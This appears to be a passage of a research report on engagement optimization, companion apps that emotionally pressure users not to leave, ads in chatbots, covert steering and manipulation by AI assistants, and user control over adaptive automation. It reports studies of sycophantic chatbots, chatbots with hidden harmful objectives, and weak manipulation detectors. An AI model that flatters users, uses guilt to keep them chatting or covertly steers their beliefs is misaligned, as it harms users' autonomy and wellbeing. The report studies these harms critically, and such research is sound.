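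Their mathematical model applies this idea to a platform that shows people a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each user has a deliberate side, which weighs whether to stay, and an impulsive side, which sometimes moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the benefit to the deliberate side, which is close to what reflective goals mean here.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to be there. Each item gives an average benefit $v$ and takes time the user could have spent on something else worth $W$. After each item, the user wants to continue with probability $q$, so this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average.

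In the second phase, the user has had enough, but impulse carries them on to another item with probability $p$ each time. This phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$ and brings no benefit. The expected length of the visit, $T$, and its net benefit to the user, $S$, are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The second phase adds to $T$ but subtracts from $S$. For example, suppose $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, and compare two ways of doubling the length of a visit:

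| Version of the platform | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Is harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A company that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the last two versions. If it makes the third version any harder to stop using, the expected benefit becomes negative and the user stops visiting. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

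In a chatbot, each reply could count as an item. A clearer explanation might raise $v$ or $q$, while a teasing question at the end of every reply might raise only $p$. The model greatly simplifies people by assuming that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit on average, which is doubtful for a new kind of product. It also treats the deliberate side as the person's true self, although someone might decide after careful thought that an idle hour with a chatbot was what they wanted.

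There is some direct evidence that people use assistants in ways they don't endorse. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories, looking for requests that the AI make a personal judgment or decision for the user, such as whether to quit a job. Participants underestimated how often they made such requests. When they saw the analysis, they often expressed dissatisfaction and said they intended to make fewer. The sample is small, and showing people a habit may itself make them feel bad about it. But usage data alone would have suggested that these people were getting what they wanted.

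### Companion apps that make it hard to say goodbye

The clearest examples of replies that keep people in a conversation come from companion apps, which offer AI friends, partners or characters. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o chat briefly with characters on six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. They looked for replies that used emotional pressure to keep the user talking, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the character would suffer. These made up 37.4% of the replies on five of the apps:

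| App | Goodbyes that met emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it had no paid extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its behavior. That is plausible, but a single comparison app is weak evidence. Some of the characters may also have been playing clingy or possessive roles, so the replies don't prove that anyone designed them to keep people from leaving.

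Whatever their origin, such replies keep people in the conversation longer. In an experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, those who got an ordinary farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four kinds of pressure had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the ordinary farewell.

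The researchers asked about four feelings. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that had continued, 75% of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, even after the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm. These people were in the second phase of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where each extra message counts as engagement but brings the user no benefit.

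An extra minute does little harm by itself. The participants had been paid to talk to an unfamiliar companion, and the effect might be larger or smaller for someone who has used the same one for months. In the three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12–23% included a goodbye. But people who had sent more messages were more likely to say one, so the heaviest users would face this kind of pressure most often.

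### Advertising and the companies' published rules

Advertising adds another party with its own target. In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said the ads would be labeled, would be separate from the answers and would not influence them, and that advertisers would not see people's conversations.

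OpenAI itself uses the conversations, however. When the test began in February, it said it would choose ads based on the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. ChatGPT's memory also draws on past chats, so the same history can help personalize an answer and select the ad beneath it. Users could turn off personalized ads. OpenAI also said it would not show ads to people it believed were under 18, or alongside sensitive subjects such as mental health.

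Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It does this in most countries, but says it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics to show ads.

Keeping ads out of the answers removes the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an assistant recommends whatever an advertiser has paid for. But a company that sells ads still earns more when people have more conversations. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it said that Claude would remain free of ads. Anthropic had a commercial reason to criticize a rival. It also earns money from people who keep using its product, though an extra hour of use by a subscriber doesn't bring in more revenue, as an extra hour from someone who sees ads might.

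OpenAI said in its January announcement that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, says that Claude shouldn't try to maximize engagement or encourage reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's interest. It allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can give working code to a student who only wants the code, but it should help a student learn if they have said they want to.

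This is close to making reflective goals the target, and it is a better aim than ratings or time spent, but it is hard to check that a model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o, and OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own." A company that commits not to optimize for time spent can also still optimize for other measures that tend to rise with it, such as thumbs-up ratings or the number of people who return each week.

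### When commercial and user interests coincide

An assistant that serves its users well often makes money too. People pay for software that fixes their code or explains induction clearly, and they leave if it stops working. Meta's team tracked needless refusals and preachy replies because they were bad for its product, and users also dislike them. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. When a later model treated users as fragile, some canceled their ChatGPT subscriptions.

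Emotional pressure may also be bad for business. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics that kept people talking also made them more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. Needy or coercive language had the strongest of these negative effects. A company that looked only at the minutes after a user says goodbye would favor tactics that it might drop if it looked at the following year.

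Kleinberg and colleagues' model also allows for a mixture, in which the changes that make a product harder to put down also make it more valuable. If the benefit of each item on the original platform in the table rises with $p$, as $v = 2 + 0.8p$, the user's net benefit grows from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, where a visit averages six items. Up to that point, the company and the user want the same thing. Engagement keeps growing after that until a visit averages almost 14 items, by which time the net benefit has fallen to zero.

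Competition can help stop a company before it gets that far, but only if users notice that they are worse off. It is therefore weakest against harms that users mistake for good service. People are much more likely to notice a chatbot that begs them not to leave than one that wrongly takes their side in an argument. Participants in the *Science* study often called the sycophantic models "objective," "fair" or "honest."

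## When does adaptation become covert steering?

Covert steering is influence on a user's beliefs, feelings or choices that works through the assistant's model of the user, is hidden from the user, and serves an aim the user has not endorsed. A person who calls a flattering chatbot fair doesn't realize how much it is influencing them. An assistant also influences a student when it chooses a hint to help them past a sticking point in a proof, but few people would object to that. Scholars who study manipulation disagree about how much it matters that the influence is hidden, compared with its aim and the harm it does.

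### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a vulnerability in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what had affected them. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because people usually know when someone is giving them reasons or taking away their options.

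The vulnerability may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or one that affects a particular person at a particular moment, such as anxiety late at night. A system with a good user model can find the second kind.

Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthier food at eye level, because this works without people noticing. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels help people think about what they are eating. They accept that the benefit might justify the cafeteria's food placement. But they argue that manipulation always has a downside, even when it leads people towards their own goals, because people no longer understand why they act as they do. For example, someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious.

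Companion apps show a weakness in this account. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, many people stayed in the chat out of politeness, even when the pressure to stay was obvious. Susser and colleagues would probably call this pressure a failed attempt at manipulation, even though it kept people there.

The requirement that manipulation be intentional is harder to apply to chatbots. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study learned from simulated ratings to encourage harmful plans in susceptible users, although nobody had told them to. Under a definition that requires intention, this counts as manipulation only if we can attribute an intention to the chatbots themselves.

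*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology makes people less autonomous. Suppose an assistant plays on a user's guilt to get them to phone their sister, and they would have decided to phone her anyway after thinking about it. They may still have acted autonomously, but they could reasonably resent the tactic.

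### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible criteria for deciding whether a machine is manipulating people, even if its designers never meant it to.

A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for these incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. For example, an assistant's reply might affect the user's mood, which affects whether they press thumbs-up, which affects the reward. A path from reply to reward then runs through the user's mood, so the assistant has an incentive to control that mood. There would be no such path if the reward depended only on whether code the assistant repaired ran.

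A system may never learn to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for cases where a system's behavior looks like planning towards an objective rather than an accident. Calling this intent doesn't imply that the system is conscious or excuse its designers. One possible test for intent is to change how users respond and see whether the system changes its behavior to keep its influence over them.

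Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. An action is harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

Carroll and colleagues raise problems with all four criteria. Incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and there is no agreed way to measure a machine's intent. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for influence to count as covert, since almost nobody understands how a chatbot was trained. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that can backfire.

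What counts as harm depends on values. In one of their examples, a program orders mathematics exercises to improve learning. It has an incentive to change what students believe and does so systematically, and students may have no idea how it chooses the exercises. It would be useless if it didn't influence them. Only the absence of harm separates this program from a manipulative one, so we can't classify it without deciding what is good for the student.

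The incentive criterion is still useful to developers because they can apply it before anyone is harmed. It also raises a doubt about OpenAI's plan, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that optimizes for long-term results has more opportunities to change people gradually, and that such changes are harder to detect. For example, a chatbot might make someone dependent on it over several months.

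### Would the user endorse it?

Another approach is to judge adaptation by what the user wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. An addict who hates the addiction acts on a desire they wish they didn't have. By this standard, an assistant serves its users when it helps them act on the desires they want to have.

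Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, defends a similar standard for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. A good nudge makes people better off in their own judgment. Sunstein compares such a nudge to a GPS device, which has better information about the route than the driver but lets the driver choose the destination.

The standard works well when people already know what they want. One of Sunstein's examples is Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad to get them. The standard also works for people who know they struggle with self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit. In an online survey Sunstein ran of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control.

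But people can endorse a result without endorsing how it came about. Suppose an assistant knew that a smoker wanted to quit, and slipped something faintly disgusting about cigarettes into unrelated answers for months. The smoker might be delighted to have quit but appalled to learn how. Frankfurt thought people can feel unfree even when they have the desires they want to have, if they realize that this is just luck. So we should ask whether users would endorse an assistant's method as well as the result.

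### Why a designer might hide an adaptation

Users can object to a method only if they notice it. Fairclough distinguishes explicit adaptations, which people consciously notice, from implicit ones, which stay in the background. For example, a help window that opens when a program detects frustration is an explicit adaptation, while game music that speeds up when the player seems bored is an implicit one.

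An explicit adaptation shows users the system's guess about their state. When a help window opens, users ask themselves whether they are stuck, and if they aren't, they know the system guessed wrong. Fairclough (2023), in *Neuroadaptive Technology and the Self*, describes users having to ask "was that me?" or "was that you?", because the feedback may reflect how they feel or only how an algorithm has interpreted their data.

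Users don't make this comparison if they never notice the adaptation. Fairclough points out that implicit adaptations therefore avoid visible false alarms, and that a system can make such adaptations much more often. But the guesses behind them may be just as wrong. The invented overload detector from earlier in this report made 171 false alarms an hour. The operator would soon turn the system off if each one opened a help window, but might never complain if each one slightly simplified the display.

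A designer who wants fewer complaints therefore has a reason to hide adaptations instead of making them more accurate. Hiding them also takes away the user's chance to correct the user model. If the system offers a student help, the student can reply, "I'm not stuck, I'm checking a special case." If it silently switches to easier problems instead, the student will probably solve them, and the system may treat those correct answers as evidence that it was right to make the problems easier.

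When OpenAI's overbearing ChatGPT model told people to stop and take a breath, they could see that it had misjudged them, and they objected. Removing the phrase solves the problem only if the model also stops misjudging people. If it still treats a calm person as distressed without showing it, complaints will fall, but its answers will still be wrong for that person.

Hiding an adaptation from users has disadvantages for designers too. Fairclough expects that people in extreme distress would want the system to acknowledge their distress, and would think the system had missed it if the system adapted silently. Explicit adaptations may also have a stronger effect on how people feel, though Fairclough calls this speculation.

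Most of a chatbot's adaptations are implicit. It changes its tone, the order of its points and what it leaves out, and users don't see the reply it would have given somebody else. Announcing every change would be tiresome. Susser and colleagues call influence covert only if people couldn't easily discover it, so an adaptation that users overlook but could easily look up is much less worrying than one they have no way to find.

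### Does knowing the user make an assistant more persuasive?

Hidden adaptation would be more dangerous if a user model made an assistant far more persuasive. The experiments found different effects on persuasiveness, partly because they measured different things.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. That would raise an even chance to about 64%. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over people was not statistically significant.

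Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Across conversations with almost 77,000 people, personalization added less than one percentage point to persuasion on average. Training models to persuade, and instructing them to fill their arguments with information, had much larger effects.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating GPT-4. The figure is also a change in odds, while the later result is a difference in points on an opinion scale. With 900 people split between several conditions, Salvi and colleagues' trial can't measure the effect of personalization precisely. The larger trial compared personalized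 with unpersonalized AI directly, so it is better evidence that a basic profile adds little to political arguments.

Profiles may matter more for other topics. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that messages tailored to people's psychological traits were more persuasive in advertising, health and politics. It describes the political results as mixed, because generic messages were already persuasive.

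Their own experiment is closer to covert steering. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or loneliness. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it, some had a hidden prosocial incentive, and others were neutral. Some versions of each type also had a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

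The average rating change of 15.7 points overstates the chatbot's influence because it counts changes in both directions and includes people who talked to a neutral chatbot. Shen and colleagues also report a standardized effect of 0.148, which would be about 3 points if they divided the average change by its spread of about 22.

The incentive did affect which way people's beliefs moved. Those who talked to a chatbot with a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. If a third of people would have moved that way otherwise, about half would with such a chatbot. Some of the "harmful" beliefs are debatable, though. One was that AI can provide emotional support, which a person might reasonably come to believe after a helpful conversation.

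Shen and colleagues tested whether having a person's profile helped other models predict how much that person's beliefs would change, and it made little difference for three of the four. They don't report whether people changed their minds more when the chatbot had their profile. They also ran several existing manipulation detectors on the conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to how much people's beliefs changed, and the relationship was weak. A developer who screens for manipulative wording could therefore miss conversations that change people's minds.

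In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), chatbots with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. A hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which adapts Shen and colleagues' chatbot to test a warning interface, accordingly defines AI manipulation by the hidden objective. On this evidence, the objective a company gives its assistant matters more than how much the assistant knows about each user's traits.

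Knowing a user's passing state could still have a larger effect. These trials mainly used lasting traits, and didn't test whether an argument works better when someone is lonely, tired or about to give up. Timing can matter even without a profile. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, one teasing sentence as people said goodbye kept them about 80 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell. A fair test would deliver the same message to some people when the system detects a particular state and to others at a random time, like the yoked groups in NASA's trials.

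### Four questions for a particular adaptation

No single account of covert steering covers every case, but we can combine the useful parts of each into four questions about an adaptation. Whose goal does it serve? Would the user endorse it if they knew about it? Can the user see and refuse it? Does it leave the user's judgment intact? Developers can answer these questions without deciding whether a machine has intentions.

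An adaptation counts as covert steering if users can't see it and wouldn't endorse its aim. Knowing whose goal the adaptation serves helps us predict whether users would endorse it. The steering is more serious the more it weakens users' judgment, because they become less able to protect themselves next time.

| Case | Whose target? | Endorsed if told? | Visible and refusable? | Judgment intact? |
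|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor quietly adjusts difficulty | The student's, if the aim is learning | Usually | Not while it is quiet | Only if the student knows how hard the problems are |
| An assistant softens bad news | The user's, or a company's that wants good ratings | Gentle wording, yes; missing facts, rarely | The wording is visible, the omissions aren't | Yes, if the important facts remain |
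| A shopping assistant detects loneliness and uses it to sell | The seller's | Very unlikely | No | No |
| An assistant detects distress and becomes more cautious | The user's and the company's | Depends on what changes | Often not | Depends on what it withholds |

A student who wants to pass an exam would probably approve of a tutor that chooses suitable problems. Carroll and colleagues note that people can consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. But a student who solves ten problems in a row because the tutor quietly made them easier may wrongly conclude that they are ready for the exam. The tutor has then misled them about their own progress, which they need to judge, even though everyone involved wants them to learn. Showing the difficulty of each problem would prevent this without changing how the tutor chooses them.

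The answer changes if the tutoring company wants more minutes of use. The tutor could keep problems just easy enough that the student never feels like stopping. The tutor looks the same to the student, but the adaptation now has an aim they would reject.

Suppose a user asks whether their savings will last through retirement, and they probably won't. An assistant that notices the user is anxious might begin gently and explain what can still be done, which most people would welcome. But it might also leave out the year the money is likely to run out, and the user could then go on spending as before.

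Checking that every sentence is true won't catch this. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. It would be better to check what the user believes after reading the reply. If the anxious user and a calm one would give very different answers to "When will the money run out?", the softening has changed the message. Some people would rather not know, but the assistant can ask them instead of inferring it from their mood.

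A shopping assistant might infer from late-night messages that a customer is lonely, then become chattier and suggest a more expensive speaker that "feels like company." Susser and colleagues describe a close parallel, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people who probably have depression, and only at the hours when they feel worst. They consider this manipulative even though these people may need a psychiatrist.

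Companies may already be able to do something similar. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

Detecting loneliness isn't wrong in itself. If the customer had written that they were lonely and asked for ways to meet people, the assistant could reasonably have suggested a pottery class. *Wired Emotions* (Steinert and Friedrich, 2019) makes a similar comparison for devices that read emotions from the brain. A device might learn the mood in which a patient is most willing to take their medicine and remind them then. A company could use the same information to choose when to sell them something.

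Human salespeople also read customers' moods, but customers know that a salesperson wants to sell and can discount the friendliness. They are less likely to do so with a shopping assistant that helped them write a difficult email that morning. A simple test for covert steering is whether the seller would be willing to print the reason for a recommendation beneath it. A seller who recommended a product because the customer seemed lonely would probably lose the sale by saying so.

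**The distressed user** is the hardest of the four cases, because both the user and the company have an interest in safety, and someone in a crisis may not be able to judge what they need. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulating someone could be justified if it were the only way to save their life, but expect such cases to be rare. Most alarms about severe distress would be false, so a system that quietly manipulated everyone it flagged would mostly manipulate people in no danger.

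When an assistant offers a crisis line, the user can see the offer and ignore it. But if the assistant silently gives a vaguer answer about medication doses, a nurse who is upset after a bad shift may not know that a fuller answer exists. There can be good reasons to withhold some information from a person at risk, but the assistant can tell the user it is doing so. The user can then correct a false alarm or ask someone else.

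Even an adaptation that calms people may have a drawback. Steinert and Friedrich imagine an apartment that changes its lighting when its occupant is angry, and ask how much of the calming the person has done. Fairclough notes that people already manage their moods with coffee, exercise and music, so whether changing someone's state is a problem depends on who controls the process. Somebody who puts on quiet music knows why they feel calmer and can turn the music off.

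### What if the system changes what the user wants?

All of this relies on the user's own judgment, which an assistant may change. After weeks of conversation, a user may approve of something they would once have rejected. If the assistant caused the change, their approval is weak evidence that it served them.

Sunstein discusses several cases of this kind. Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving, until vivid warnings persuade him to stop. Afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Mary prefers whichever health plan she gets by default, whether it's a cheap one with limited coverage or an expensive one that covers more. Thomas, who is seriously ill, doesn't know whether to have an operation. He follows his doctor's advice, whether the doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing the operation or by having it.

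**Earlier preferences**, the ones people had before the influence, have the advantage that the system can't have shaped them. But by that standard, Jonathan's change of heart would be a failure, and so would teaching a student who hates proofs to enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues likewise object to treating every significant change from a person's initial state as harmful, since people change anyway and many changes are good for them. Mary and Thomas may have had no earlier preference to consult.

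Some researchers try to solve this by estimating how people would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues call these changes natural shifts, and admit that the comparison is hard to define. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a search engine, a friend, a rival chatbot or nothing. A natural shift would also be a poor standard if a person's views would have become more extreme without the system.

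Judging adaptation by users' **later preferences** allows for people to grow, but a system can meet this standard by changing its users until they approve. Mary approves of whichever plan she gets. Sunstein quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother, as an extreme case. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right, and they rated its answers more highly. Their approval may partly result from the influence we are trying to assess.

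Bayes' rule shows when later approval is informative:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approves})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approves})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{approves} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approves} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Suppose an influence is equally likely to be good or bad for a user. If 90% of people approve of good influence afterwards and 30% approve of bad influence, a user's approval raises the chance that it was good from 50% to 75%. If the influence also changes people's standards, so that 88% approve of the bad kind, approval raises the chance to only about 51%. These numbers are invented, but a company could measure something similar by steering two randomly chosen groups of users in opposite directions and asking each group whether it was satisfied. If both groups were equally satisfied, their answers wouldn't show which direction was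 better.

**Informed preferences** are what people would want if they had the relevant facts and no biases. They seem to avoid both problems, and they come closest to what "reflective goals" means here. For example, a user who learned that a chatbot takes everyone's side might well stop trusting its verdict on their argument with a friend.

But there may be no such preference to find. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), a reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden argues that Sunstein and his co-author Richard Thaler switch between two meanings of their standard. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden's objection that "latent" preferences, supposedly hidden beneath people's errors, have no basis in psychology. Thomas could learn every fact about his operation and still decide differently depending on which facts his doctor stressed.

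Sunstein concedes that his standard doesn't always give a single answer, but argues that it still rules some out. In another example, a cafeteria's new layout leads a customer, Gretchen, to choose salad instead of the heavier meals she used to enjoy. If she disliked the salad, the layout would fail his standard. Where people would be content either way, Sunstein suggests studying their welfare directly or looking at what informed people actively choose.

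For assistants, a practical approach is to ask people both before and after. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking social media users how much time they want to spend on a service next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. The two answers can combine in four ways:

| Wanted it before? | Approves afterwards? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Probably support, as with Luke's reminders |
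| Yes | No | The user has learned something, or it didn't work as they hoped |
| No | No | The assistant should stop |
| No | Yes | Either growth or successful manipulation |

Jonathan and Orwell's hero both belong in the last row, but they changed in different ways. Jonathan saw a warning, could have ignored it, and would presumably still approve if somebody explained why it was so vivid. An assistant's developer should therefore need more than later approval to justify a change the user didn't ask for. The influence should have been open at the time, and the user should still approve after learning how it worked and what it was for.

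This standard is demanding, and it won't settle every case. Someone might accept a full explanation only because they have come to trust the assistant over months of use. Disapproval is easier to interpret. If a user objects even after an assistant has had months to win them over, the objection deserves a lot of weight.

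## What control over the loop can users be given?

A user's objection matters only if they can act on it. Users could choose when the assistant adapts, answer a question before the assistant acts on a guess, learn to read their own state, or see and edit the user model. Researchers have tried all four, mostly in simulated cockpits, and each takes some of the user's time or attention.

### Choosing when the machine helps

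Adaptable automation seems to keep people in charge because the operator chooses its level and can change it. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of having to make those choices. Students steered with a joystick while keeping two tanks at the right level and watching for faults. They could press the space bar as often as they liked to have the machine steer for ten seconds. Other students received the same schedule of handovers but had no say in it.

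The students who chose when to get help did worse than the yoked group. Their average error on the tanks was 183, compared with 128, and they rated their workload at 73 out of 100, compared with 61. Both groups got the same help at the same times, so the most likely explanation is that deciding when to ask for it was an extra task.

In a companion experiment, the students' own EEG controlled the switching. These students performed no better than their yoked partners, so the experiment did not replicate the advantage that Prinzel and colleagues found for well-timed switching in their 2001 joystick trial. The EEG group performed about as well as the students who used the space bar, but reported 20% less workload.

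That last comparison is between two separate experiments, which may have given different amounts of help. For most students with the space bar, the machine steered only about 7% of the time. If the EEG loop took over more often, some of the lower workload could come from having less to do.

The students who pressed the space bar most steered worst. Bailey and colleagues think managing the automation distracted them, but students who were already struggling would have had more reason to press the bar.

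Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, a study for NASA, looked at another cost, which is losing track of who is doing what. Seventeen students controlled the water in two reservoirs while also responding to warnings on four gauges. The gauges could run automatically, and the experiment varied who switched them over:

| Who switched the gauges | Warnings handled correctly | Accidental responses while the gauges were automatic |
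|---|---|---|
| The person, both ways | 86% | 1.4% |
| The machine to automatic, the person back to manual | 93% | 6.1% |
| The machine, both ways | 87% | 9.4% |

People who switched modes themselves seldom forgot which mode they were in, but they used the automation less and missed more warnings. The switching method made no difference to how well people controlled the reservoirs, which was the main task. Montgomery did not collect workload ratings, so the study can't show whether choosing felt like extra work here too.

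The scoring may have encouraged students to keep control, because they earned no points for warnings the machine handled. The students who did all their own switching scored highest, but their lead disappeared when Montgomery gave credit for those warnings.

Control can benefit users even when it doesn't improve their performance. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. The experiment compared a speed that adjusted automatically to how close the person was, a speed the person set with buttons, and a fixed speed. People whose robot adjusted itself worked fastest and felt more absorbed in the task. Those with the buttons reported more autonomy, but also higher demands. The sample is too small to settle which is better.

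Johnson cites experiments in which performance-triggered automation left people more tired and anxious. These results also support giving the operator some control, although performance hardly differed between the methods.

For a chat assistant, this evidence suggests that letting users set a few lasting preferences, such as "hints only," would work better than constantly asking them to choose. Vetoing a change also takes less effort than choosing one, because users have to think about it only when something has gone wrong. Johnson concludes that people's trust in adaptive automation is healthier when they can see its changes and quickly override them.

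### Asking before acting

An assistant can also propose a change and leave the decision to the user. In a second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery tested a hybrid in which the computer sounded a tone when it was time to switch and the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the tone and their performance stayed past the limit, a display turned blue, then green, yellow and red.

In the first experiment, people made more accidental responses when the machine did all the switching than when it switched only to automatic. The hybrid removed that difference, perhaps because pressing the key helped people remember the current mode. But with the hybrid, people used the automation less than when the machine switched it on for them, and they handled 90% of warnings correctly instead of 95%. Some warnings may have been missed because people could decline help.

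Experienced operators also seem to benefit when automation needs their consent. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do simulated flight tasks with software that modeled their workload. In some sessions the software forced a handover, and in others the pilot could decide whether to accept it. With voluntary handovers, pilots understood the situation better, relied on the automation more appropriately, and spent less time checking tasks the machine was already doing.

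Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how sure the system is and what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that its guess is right, $B$ the benefit of a correct adaptation, $L$ the loss from a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the user answers accurately, the expected values are

$$\text{act: } pB-(1-p)L \qquad \text{ask: } pB-c \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0$$

Asking is better than acting when $(1-p)L$ is greater than $c$, and better than doing nothing when $pB$ is greater than $c$. Suppose, with invented values, that $B$ and $L$ are both 10. If the burden of a question, $c$, is 1, the system should ask whenever its confidence, $p$, is between 10% and 90%. If $c$ is 4, because the question breaks the user's concentration, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

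The hypothetical overload detector from the discussion of operator state was right about 32% of the time when it raised an alarm. At that rate, a tutor that acted on every alarm would do more harm than good, with an expected value of −3.6. Asking a question that burdened the student only slightly would raise the value to 2.2, but asking a very burdensome one would be worse than leaving the student alone.

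The wording of the question greatly affects $c$. "Would you like a hint or the whole step?" takes a second to answer and doesn't mention the student's feelings. "You seem frustrated. Is that right?" requires the student to examine their mood, and might annoy someone who was calm. Offering a hint or the whole step is also more useful, because a frustrated student may want either one.

The aviation results may not transfer to questions about feelings. Nobody in those experiments had to say whether they were upset, and people asked that question may give a polite answer or not know. The assistant also shouldn't ask about everything. When choosing between two slightly different explanations, it can pick one and let the user reply.

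### Learning to read one's own state

A person who knows their own state can correct it before the machine needs to intervene. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001), in *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques*, tried to teach this skill using NASA's EEG engagement index. They divided the index into six levels. At the lowest level, the computer made a joystick task harder. At levels 2 through 5, people did an easier version by hand, and at level 6 the computer took over the task.

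Six students had two 30-minute training sessions. In the first, they could see their level on the screen and tried to stay at 3 or 4. In the second, they estimated their level whenever a tone sounded and got feedback from the computer on how close they were. All six learned to identify their level correctly 70% of the time.

The students' 70% accuracy may show less self-knowledge than it appears to, because they had just practiced staying at two of the six levels. Someone who was always at level 3 or 4 could get half the answers right by guessing between the two, compared with about 17% for guessing among six equally common levels.

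Six other students had the same training with false feedback, in which the level on the screen was one too high or too low. A further six had no feedback. A week later, everyone did the task for 30 minutes without any display:

| Training | Changes of task mode | Tracking error | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate feedback | 19 | 2.0 | 38 |
| False feedback | 41 | 7.8 | 59 |
| No feedback | 40 | 6.6 | 67 |

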